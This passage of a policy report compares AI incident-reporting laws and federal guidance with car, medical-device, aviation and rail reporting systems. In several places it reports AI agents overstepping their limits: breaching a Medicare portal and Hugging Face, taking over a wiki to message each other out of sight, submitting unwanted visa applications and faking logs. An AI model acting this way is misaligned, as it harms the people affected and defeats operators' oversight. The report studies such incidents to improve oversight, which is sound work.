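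The notification is confidential, and press accounts give little of its content. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

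Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation of the breach, but The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Receiving a request is therefore not much evidence that a company broke the law. But the Commission can now fine a company that supplies incomplete information up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

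### Failures below the threshold

None of these laws would clearly require a report of the 400 wrong denials in the invented insurance case. The vendor probably isn't a frontier developer, and the $3 million cost is far below the $1 billion threshold. A patient who went home too early might have been injured, but SB 53 covers a single injury only when it results from unauthorized access to a model's weights or from loss of control.

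The EU's trigger is broader, since serious harm to one person's health is enough. But the vendor's duty depends on whether the agent is a high-risk system. The act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that sets prices or assesses risk for health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. It doesn't clearly include a private insurer's claims agent. If the agent did qualify and a patient came to serious harm, the health insurer would have to tell the vendor and the regulator.

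Many other AI failures fall below California's threshold, including fake nude images of students, a false tip to the police and 20 unwanted visa applications. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it. They cite OpenAI as an example of what happens when companies choose when to report. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal for Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized.

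SB 53 covers catastrophes, and a state with a small reporting office has reason not to require a report of every chatbot mistake. Other regulators can deal with everyday harms, as the insurance regulator did with the nine complaints in the invented case. But Arnold and Llerena argue that under a law limited to mass death or enormous damage, the government learns little that it wouldn't learn anyway. They would base the duty to report on how much officials would learn from a report. It would then cover unexpected behavior, new abilities in dangerous fields and security failures.

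General US laws fill a few gaps. As Merken and Scarcella explain, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. Neither rule would apply to the hypothetical insurer, because no data leaked and nobody hacked anything.

### The federal steps of October 2026

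After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI.) Hoefer reports that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a way for companies to notify the government. It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused, since no federal law generally requires such reports.

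Three federal agencies, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity), then published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten practices are voluntary and cover the training and testing of AI agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer's summary, companies should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with and look for an incident's root cause before they restart an agent.

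The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or security measures its operator has set. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. If an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the event doesn't count as a control incident on that basis. A control near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but didn't become one.

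These definitions would have covered events that the state laws missed. On 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI's responders found that an internal server had been taken over. The takeover was probably already a control incident. Reporting it then might have brought in outside help, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognized what they had found.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look like a control incident, because the model left its practice environment and used a live government site. The false police tip is less clear, because Anthropic could argue that the model was following its instruction to make up tasks.

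The federal definition has a much lower threshold for harm than the state laws, but it covers only agents that exceed their limits, and many failures in ordinary business use are mistakes made within those limits. The hypothetical insurance agent would fall outside the definition no matter how many claims it denied, because it did its assigned job with the access it was given and got the answer wrong.

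Federal rules could eventually replace California's. State law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, even if they don't require reports to the state.

### What protection comes with a report

A company that files a report gets some secrecy but little protection in court. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, and officials who share them must consider trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The exemption doesn't make a report legally privileged, so a plaintiff can ask the company for its copy in discovery. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, can read the state's copy.

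Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, act legal notes, but a regulator can still act on the facts in it. The federal practices can't create a privilege either, because they are only guidance.

Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. Giving an internal analysis to a regulator may also waive legal privilege over it, so a cautious lawyer would advise a client to report only the minimum required.

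The same conflict affects Article 73, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes as both an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable.

### For and against confidential filing

Secrecy is easiest to justify in the first days after a failure. A detailed public report could show attackers an unfixed flaw or identify a victim that is still repairing its systems. Companies are also likely to give a regulator more detail if competitors won't see their designs. Arnold and Llerena want states to collect much more information than they do now, and they treat clear confidentiality rules as one of the conditions for doing so.

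Article 78 allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential reports with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn about an American company's failure from European officials.

When incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't check the company or the regulator, and sometimes can't even tell whether a report exists. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other for two months. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission would not say when it received the report described by The Next Web. Without the filing or its date, readers can't tell which account is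 right, or whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

Euractiv also says OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers say OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says it couldn't confirm this and that the agents were doing harmless tasks. Outside researchers also discovered the wiki takeover, and a duty to report is little use for incidents the company hasn't noticed.

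California's decision on the Hugging Face breach was open to debate only because OpenAI had published the facts. If a company had reported a similar event to the state privately, and officials had decided it needed no action, nobody could have challenged them. Arnold and Llerena also worry that information will sit in a state agency that lacks the staff or authority to use it. They credit outside experts, including employees of rival companies, with much of the early analysis of the breach.

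The need for secrecy often fades once engineers have fixed a flaw. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a brief notice at first and a full report after it has dealt with the incident. A law could also require the company to publish a version at that stage, with victims' names and security details removed, but none of the laws in the table does so.

### GovAI's recommendations and the objections

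*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The first two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Together they would have covered most of the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

One objection is that a regulator that asked for every suspicious event could receive more reports than it could read. Anthropic's wider search of its own records covered millions of transcripts and found no further serious case. Developers would also need a common scale for deciding which near misses are serious, and NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scores to future work. As a partial answer, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less serious events into periodic reports.

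A broader duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a firm that had to report everything it found might search its old records less. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that some companies will skip risk assessments if only those that carry them out have something to report. A reporting law therefore needs minimum standards for monitoring, which cost money and may be hard to enforce.

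GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The limits on METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach show why. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, but they couldn't say whether the company had ignored warnings.

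An investigator with legal powers would not need to accept such terms. Companies could fairly object that outsiders would see trade secrets and dangerous security details, and that an investigation could delay repairs. Investigators may also lack independence, since many people qualified to do this work have worked for an AI developer or hope to. These are good reasons to limit who sees the evidence and to choose investigators carefully, but weaker reasons to let the company under investigation set the questions.

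The most contested recommendation is to test safe harbors, which are legal provisions that rule out a specific penalty for those who meet a set condition, such as reporting promptly. Safe harbors could make early, candid reports less risky. GovAI proposes only a pilot, which seems right because nobody has shown that legal protection would bring in more reports from AI companies.

A safe harbor could let a company escape punishment for carelessness by reporting it, and so lead the company to take less care. Kesari's study of identity theft suggests that fear of exposure can prevent harm. A safe harbor might also block an injured person's claim. Legislators could reduce both problems by waiving only the regulator's fines, still allowing private lawsuits, and excluding companies that report late or leave out important facts. But a narrower safe harbor would be less reassuring to a company that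 mainly worries about lawsuits.

GovAI also wants a more reliable way to tell whose agent did something, which would have helped Hugging Face when agents it couldn't identify attacked it. However, agents that fake their own logs might also remove an identifying label, and so could anyone running a downloaded model. GovAI wants rules on which data developers must preserve, but logs can contain users' private conversations. It also wants developers to plan repairs, regulators to check that developers make them, and the lessons to be shared across the industry.

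All seven recommendations concern frontier AI, so the vendor and the health insurer in the invented case would have no new duty to report. The state's insurance regulator would still depend on complaints from patients who noticed that something was wrong.

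## Public data on vehicle and medical-device failures

Makers of cars and medical devices must report certain failures to US regulators, including failures of products that use AI, and the regulators publish most of what they receive. They can also act on the reports through existing powers, such as recalls. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) suggests that agencies could use their existing powers to handle some of the problems that AI incident reports uncover. Both reporting systems have run for years, so they give a fair idea of what outsiders would learn if AI incident reports became public.

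### What carmakers must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or the "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) feature it sells to car owners, needs an attentive human driver.

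NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash involving an automated driving or driver-assistance system if someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving, they must also report a crash if a vehicle was towed. The order covers a crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended, even if it handed back control two seconds before impact. Robotaxi companies report less serious crashes monthly. They can omit a crash that did less than $1,000 of damage if another car hit theirs, but not if theirs did the hitting.

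The deadline starts the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the account. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's current crash-reporting rules took effect on 16 June 2025. The agency's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Companies no longer file scheduled updates when they have nothing new to add, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle was towed away. Counts from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

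The amendment also generally lets one company report a crash on behalf of all those involved, unless another has materially different information. This removes duplicate reports, which can contain useful details. Wei and Heim note that in the aviation regulator's wildlife-collision data, reports from air-traffic staff added information to 7% of reports that had also come from other sources.

Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the roads and conditions the system is designed for), and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA doesn't allow such claims for the other fields, because police and existing crash databases already make that kind of information public. It tells companies to mark only the passages that need protection, but it withholds everything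 they properly claim from the public until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

### What Tesla and Waymo leave visible

Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its driver-assistance narratives, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). It also hides the software version and the operational design domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives, but Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Its monthly count reached a record 236 in July 2026, including four fatal crashes (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*).

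The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its crash narratives. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from June 2026, with only the day and street names missing. The Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, in one of two left-turn lanes. A speeding SUV crossed two lanes, swerved and hit it from behind, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to the hospital with serious injuries.

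A redacted Tesla report still gives the city, month, type of road and speed before the crash, so it can show that a car had stopped but not why. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on, and Tesla redacted the reason. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, the driver may have stopped, or the car may have broken down. Mistaken braking by the software could point to a defect in every car that runs it, while a driver's decision to stop might concern only that driver.

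Lambert's news site, Electrek, is trying to match the redacted reports to fatal crashes reported in the local press. Its staff convert the time in each report to local time, then compare the time, city and vehicle with what police announced. This can reveal who died, but not the cause of the crash unless police or a court publishes it. The method depends on press coverage, so it will miss most nonfatal crashes.

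If the vendor in the invented insurance case redacted its narrative in the same way, other insurers could count the 400 wrong denials but wouldn't know to check how their own agents treat blank fields.

### Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes

Tesla also used to redact its robotaxi crash narratives, and was the only automated-driving company to redact all of them. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) could therefore do little more than calculate a crash rate. It divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of collision, and Fortune couldn't tell from the count who had caused the crashes.

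In May Tesla refiled its reports with the narratives visible. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes each one, and they fall into these groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle or rider hit the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla, driving itself, hit a fixed or parked object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |
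| A punctured tire touched a curb as the Tesla pulled over | 1 |

Nearly half of the crashes were probably not the robotaxi's fault, and the secrecy had made Tesla look worse than necessary. In seven others, however, the robotaxi hit a fence, chain, pole or similar object.

The two remote-operator crashes are the most informative. In each, the car was stuck, a safety monitor on board asked for help, and a remote operator took over and drove it into a fence or a construction barricade. Remote workers at other companies usually advise the driving software instead of driving the car themselves, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The reports list the automated system as engaged in all 17 crashes, so a reader without the narratives would have blamed the software for two crashes that happened while a person was driving.

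A public narrative can still leave out a lot. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a three-sentence report from September 2026. A robotaxi drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at about 29 miles an hour, and one of its two riders reported seeking medical care. Tesla doesn't say whether the car detected the pothole.

### The case for redaction

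Tesla argued in court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. The argument is most persuasive for the version field, since a competitor could use it to see whether each software update had reduced crashes, though customers could use it for the same purpose.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. A federal judge accepted that disclosing Tesla's version data and narratives would cause competitive harm, but held that NHTSA had not shown this for the operational design domain (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026)). Tesla released its robotaxi narratives about a month after that ruling was reported. Waymo and others had published theirs all along. These disclosures suggest that a company can usually describe a crash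 without giving away much of value. Tesla has not released its narratives for driver-assistance crashes, which are far more numerous.

The law forbids NHTSA to disclose information that qualifies as confidential. NHTSA also removes exact dates and part of each vehicle's identification number from the data it publishes, to protect people's privacy. Its staff can read the full reports, so withholding this information from the public doesn't stop them from looking for defects.

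But outsiders sometimes need to check the regulator's work too. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, NHTSA reported that crash rates in Teslas had fallen after the company added its Autosteer feature. *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (Wolfe, 2019) describes how Randy Whitfield, a skeptical researcher, had to sue to get the data behind that claim. He found that mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars, and that the crash rate had gone up among the cars with complete records.

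### Why the counts don't rank carmakers

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so its crash counts have no measure of exposure. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Tesla's cars send such data, so Tesla's 85% share of the reports probably overstates its share of the crashes. Lambert also thinks Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance on than anyone else.

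Outsiders can try to calculate crash rates using a company's own mileage figures. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026. The number rose 186% from a year earlier on city streets and 160% on highways. Motorhead combines NHTSA's data with mileage from Tesla's FSD safety reports and concludes that crashes grew faster than miles driven.

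That may be right, but the redactions make it hard to confirm. The hidden version field would separate FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes. Without it, a rate calculated this way could divide crashes from both systems by miles from only one. City driving, which is harder, also grew from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's reports. A fair comparison would need crashes and miles for the same software on the same kinds of road, and only Tesla has both.

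### What Cruise left out in 2023

The company involved in a crash writes the narrative, and it can also leave facts out of the version that regulators read. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

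Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. In meetings with officials the next day, Cruise employees tried to play the full video and relied on it to show the dragging, which they didn't mention aloud, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise commissioned and published. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

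The later fines were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise took its whole US fleet off the road, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

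The facts came out because the crash was on video and several agencies were asking about it. A structured form alone would not have revealed the omission, since "pedestrian struck" was true.

### AI-enabled devices in the FDA's database

Reports about medical devices go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors and patients can file voluntarily. The FDA removes patients' identities and trade secrets before publication. Under its rules, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

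Unlike Tesla's driver-assistance reports, most MAUDE reports include a readable account of the event, but the account often doesn't mention the algorithm. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) potentially involved the AI and that another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. The share of events in which the AI played a part could therefore be anywhere from 25% or less to about 60%, a range too wide to guide a hospital's choice of device.

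*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 266 events from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with input data, such as poor-quality images, contributed to 82% of them. Mistakes in using the device accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. These findings are useful to hospitals, which can check their images and train their staff. They are weaker evidence that the algorithms rarely fail, because a missed tumor is much harder to notice than a rejected scan.

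In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical-device reports, linked to devices authorized from 2010 to 2023. The reports were heavily concentrated in a few products, and many had missing data. The researchers also argue that the FDA's categories of death, injury and malfunction fit AI badly. For example, an algorithm can become less accurate when a hospital's mix of patients changes, even if nothing has malfunctioned in the usual sense. MAUDE has no standard field for the patient mix, the software version's training data or a gradual loss of accuracy.

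### Malfunctions outside the public database

For about two decades, MAUDE was also missing millions of reports that the FDA had received. Under a program called alternative summary reporting, the agency let some manufacturers send periodic spreadsheets of known problems instead of individual reports, and it kept the spreadsheets out of the public database. The FDA considered this more efficient because its reviewers would learn little from another full report of a problem they already understood. The program also saved manufacturers paperwork, but doctors who searched MAUDE had no indication that reports were missing.

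Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) that manufacturers had filed at least 1.1 million incidents through the program since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database, MAUDE, had 84 malfunction reports for 2016, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who relied on MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the malfunctions known to the FDA. The staplers didn't use AI, but an agency could make the same exception for any product with many routine failures, which AI products may well have.

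The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released more than 5 million of the old records. Manufacturers can still summarize similar malfunctions in one report under a newer program, but those summaries appear in MAUDE with the number of events each covers, so researchers have to add up the events instead of counting reports.

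## Confidential reporting in aviation and rail

Carmakers and device makers send their incident reports to agencies that can fine them, but pilots in the US can report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA has collected these reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. ASRS is the best-known example of protected reporting, in which a statute or rule limits the use of a report against the person or firm that made it. According to Wei and Heim, people who want voluntary reporting for AI often suggest copying ASRS.

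### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

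The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, and most aviation organizations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains why they distrusted the agency. Participants in an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions believed that it had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA had also promised immunity to people who reported near misses, then withdrawn the promise after about a year. Reports fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme.

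The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports as an "honest broker". According to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites, the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so the change of recipient probably mattered as much as the waiver. Pilots' and controllers' organizations also agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database.

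### From the pilot's form to the public database

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude. Nobody is hurt, but she may have broken a federal rule and could have her license suspended. She sends NASA a form describing the event. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (Advisory Circular 00-46F, 2021) explains what happens next.

Two analysts screen each report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They delete anything that could identify the reporter or the other people involved. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, keeps no copy of it, and eventually destroys the original report. The analysts include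 retired controllers and active and retired pilots, but NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the FAA to use the report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. The FAA might still learn of her mistake from a controller. In that case it can record a violation, but section 12.3 of the circular promises not to fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

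- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The regulation and the circular treat deliberate violations differently from crimes and accidents:

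| Event | What NASA does with the report | Can the FAA penalize the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation that meets all four conditions | Removes names and keeps the original from the FAA | No fine or suspension |
| Inadvertent violation, but she reports late or has a recent violation | The same | Yes, using evidence from elsewhere |
| Deliberate violation that isn't a crime | The same | Yes, using evidence from elsewhere |
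| Accident | Sends it, with names, to the FAA and to federal accident investigators | Yes, and it can use the report |
| Crime | Sends it, with names, to the FAA and the Justice Department | Yes, and it can use the report |

The FAA could change the waiver of penalties more easily than the ban on using reports, because the ban is a regulation and the waiver is a policy in a circular that states its contents lack the force of law.

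### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The original waiver was broader, with a single report protecting everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He counted 116 cases from 1976 and 1977 in which immunity had stopped the FAA from acting against airline pilots, compared with 324 actions it had completed. He said one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also reported that the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing significant from the system.

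Pilots and controllers replied that people would stop filing reports. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, pointed out that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency didn't ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. The two sides compromised. Since then, the waiver has protected only the person who files the report. That person must prove the filing date, and an earlier violation can disqualify them.

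*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) shows that reports rose from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000, and NASA received 106,087 in 2023. This growth is weak evidence about immunity, because air travel also grew and the new rule gave each crew member a reason to file separately. But it suggests that a reporting system can survive without protecting repeat offenders or people who never file.

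### What two million reports can and can't show

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. Some alerts led directly to fixes. In one early case, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. More recently, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking after NASA issued an alert that crews could misread it.

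The reports are especially useful for human error, which is hard to explain from instrument data. About 70% of the early reports mentioned it, and a NASA official told Congress that people often disclosed mistakes they would not tell anyone else about. NASA's independence also helps when the FAA itself is at fault. NASA's briefing lists 1,556 alerts by subject for 2014 to 2023, and 296 of them (19%) concerned air traffic control, which the FAA runs.

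Confidential reports do not give a failure rate. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify or validate reports. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) concludes that voluntary reports can't produce statistically valid measures of safety. In 2020, NASA received 65,656 reports, 39% fewer than in 2019, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is almost no evidence of how safely the remaining flights operated. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, describes a similar problem in a program for charter operators, where a fall in reports may mean only that fewer employees took part.

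Showing that ASRS has made flying safer is harder still. NASA credits it with contributing to several major changes, including the rule against nonessential conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of flight. But other evidence and other agencies contributed too, and NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The National Research Council wrote that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of lesser incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. NASA has no authority to order a repair. According to Corrie, an evaluation by the FAA and NASA had found by 1997 that the alert process needed improvement.

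The best evidence for the system is therefore the list of specific hazards that somebody fixed after an alert. That is enough to justify a cheap reporting program, but it doesn't show how much of aviation's safety record is due to confidential reporting rather than to better aircraft, training and accident investigation.

### Compulsory reports with protection in the EU

The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes some safety reporting mandatory and protects the people who report. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain others must report listed types of safety event within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. People can report anything else through a separate voluntary channel.

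The regulation bases its protections on "just culture", a principle that shields front-line staff from punishment for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or willful violations. Authorities must keep names out of the national database. Employers may not penalize staff because of a report unless the conduct was willful or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Governments agree not to bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation they know about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies.

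A legal duty to report should bring in more reports of events several people saw. It helps less with a mistake only one person noticed, because nobody else would know a report was missing. The number of reports in the EU therefore still depends partly on trust. The EU's AI Act puts its reporting duties on companies and has no comparable just-culture rule for the employees involved.

### Why few railroads joined

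The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began a similar program, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), in 2007 and also chose NASA to run it. By August 2022, only 23 of the nearly 800 US railroads had joined, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor.

After a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all seven Class I railroads, the largest freight railroads, indicated that they would join the federal close call reporting program (FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*). *Freight Railroads Don't Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds* summarizes an investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, which found that only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had begun limited trials. A federal working group meant to encourage the others to join had disbanded.

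The total has grown slightly, to more than 25 according to the Trains opinion piece *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, last updated on 24 August 2026, still lists Norfolk Southern's program as a pilot.

The number of workers is a better measure of coverage than the number of railroads, because the list of railroads includes both the Philadelphia region's transit agency and the Strasburg Rail Road, a small tourist line. Norfolk Southern's pilot covered about 1,000 people when it began in 2024, while full participation by the Class I railroads would add more than 100,000, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024).

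A difference in design probably explains much of the gap between the two industries. Any pilot can send NASA a report without her airline's approval, and the FAA's waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties. C3RS shields railroad workers from company discipline as well as from the FRA, but only if their employer has joined, which means giving up some of its power to discipline them.

Licensing explains less than one might expect, because locomotive engineers and conductors also need federal certification and so also have a penalty to avoid. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2026 rule, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors*, made permanent the relief from certain certification requirements that the agency had long given participating railroads.

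The need for an employer's consent can't be the whole explanation either. Airlines run their own confidential programs, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, in partnership with the FAA and usually with unions. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 262 operators with 767 such programs. But these programs can lapse too. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that disagreements had led to the suspension of pilots' programs at four airlines, and that federal officials were urging everyone involved to restore them.

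Railroads may also have doubted that C3RS was worth the effort. Wei and Heim cite research in which some companies withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Participants told the GAO that the program had given them more safety information and improved their safety culture, but the GAO also found that the FRA and NASA were not communicating the lessons well to the rest of the industry. Railroads outside the program therefore had little evidence of its benefits, and the Class I companies already had internal reporting programs.

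A newer study, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), aimed to document how one railroad had put its pilot into practice and to suggest improvements, so it won't settle whether C3RS prevents accidents.

### The case for an AI version

AI companies are in some ways where airlines were in 1974. Several developers found break-ins by their own models only after OpenAI disclosed one, which suggests that a confidential warning could have prompted them to look sooner. Wei and Heim name Shrishak (2023) and Croxton and colleagues (2024) among those who favor a system like the FAA's. One attraction is that such a system could collect reports of near misses, which, by one estimate Wei and Heim cite, occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

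In the invented insurance case, the vendor's employee could report the blank-field error to a neutral agency, which could warn other insurers without naming the vendor. A clerk who caught the error before any letters went out could report it too.

Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information, so they may refuse to take part, as most railroads did. Failures of general-purpose AI also occur in many industries and involve far more kinds of organization than aviation does. The FAA's company-based programs rely on unions, which barely exist in AI. And the close cooperation with industry that helps those programs work could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

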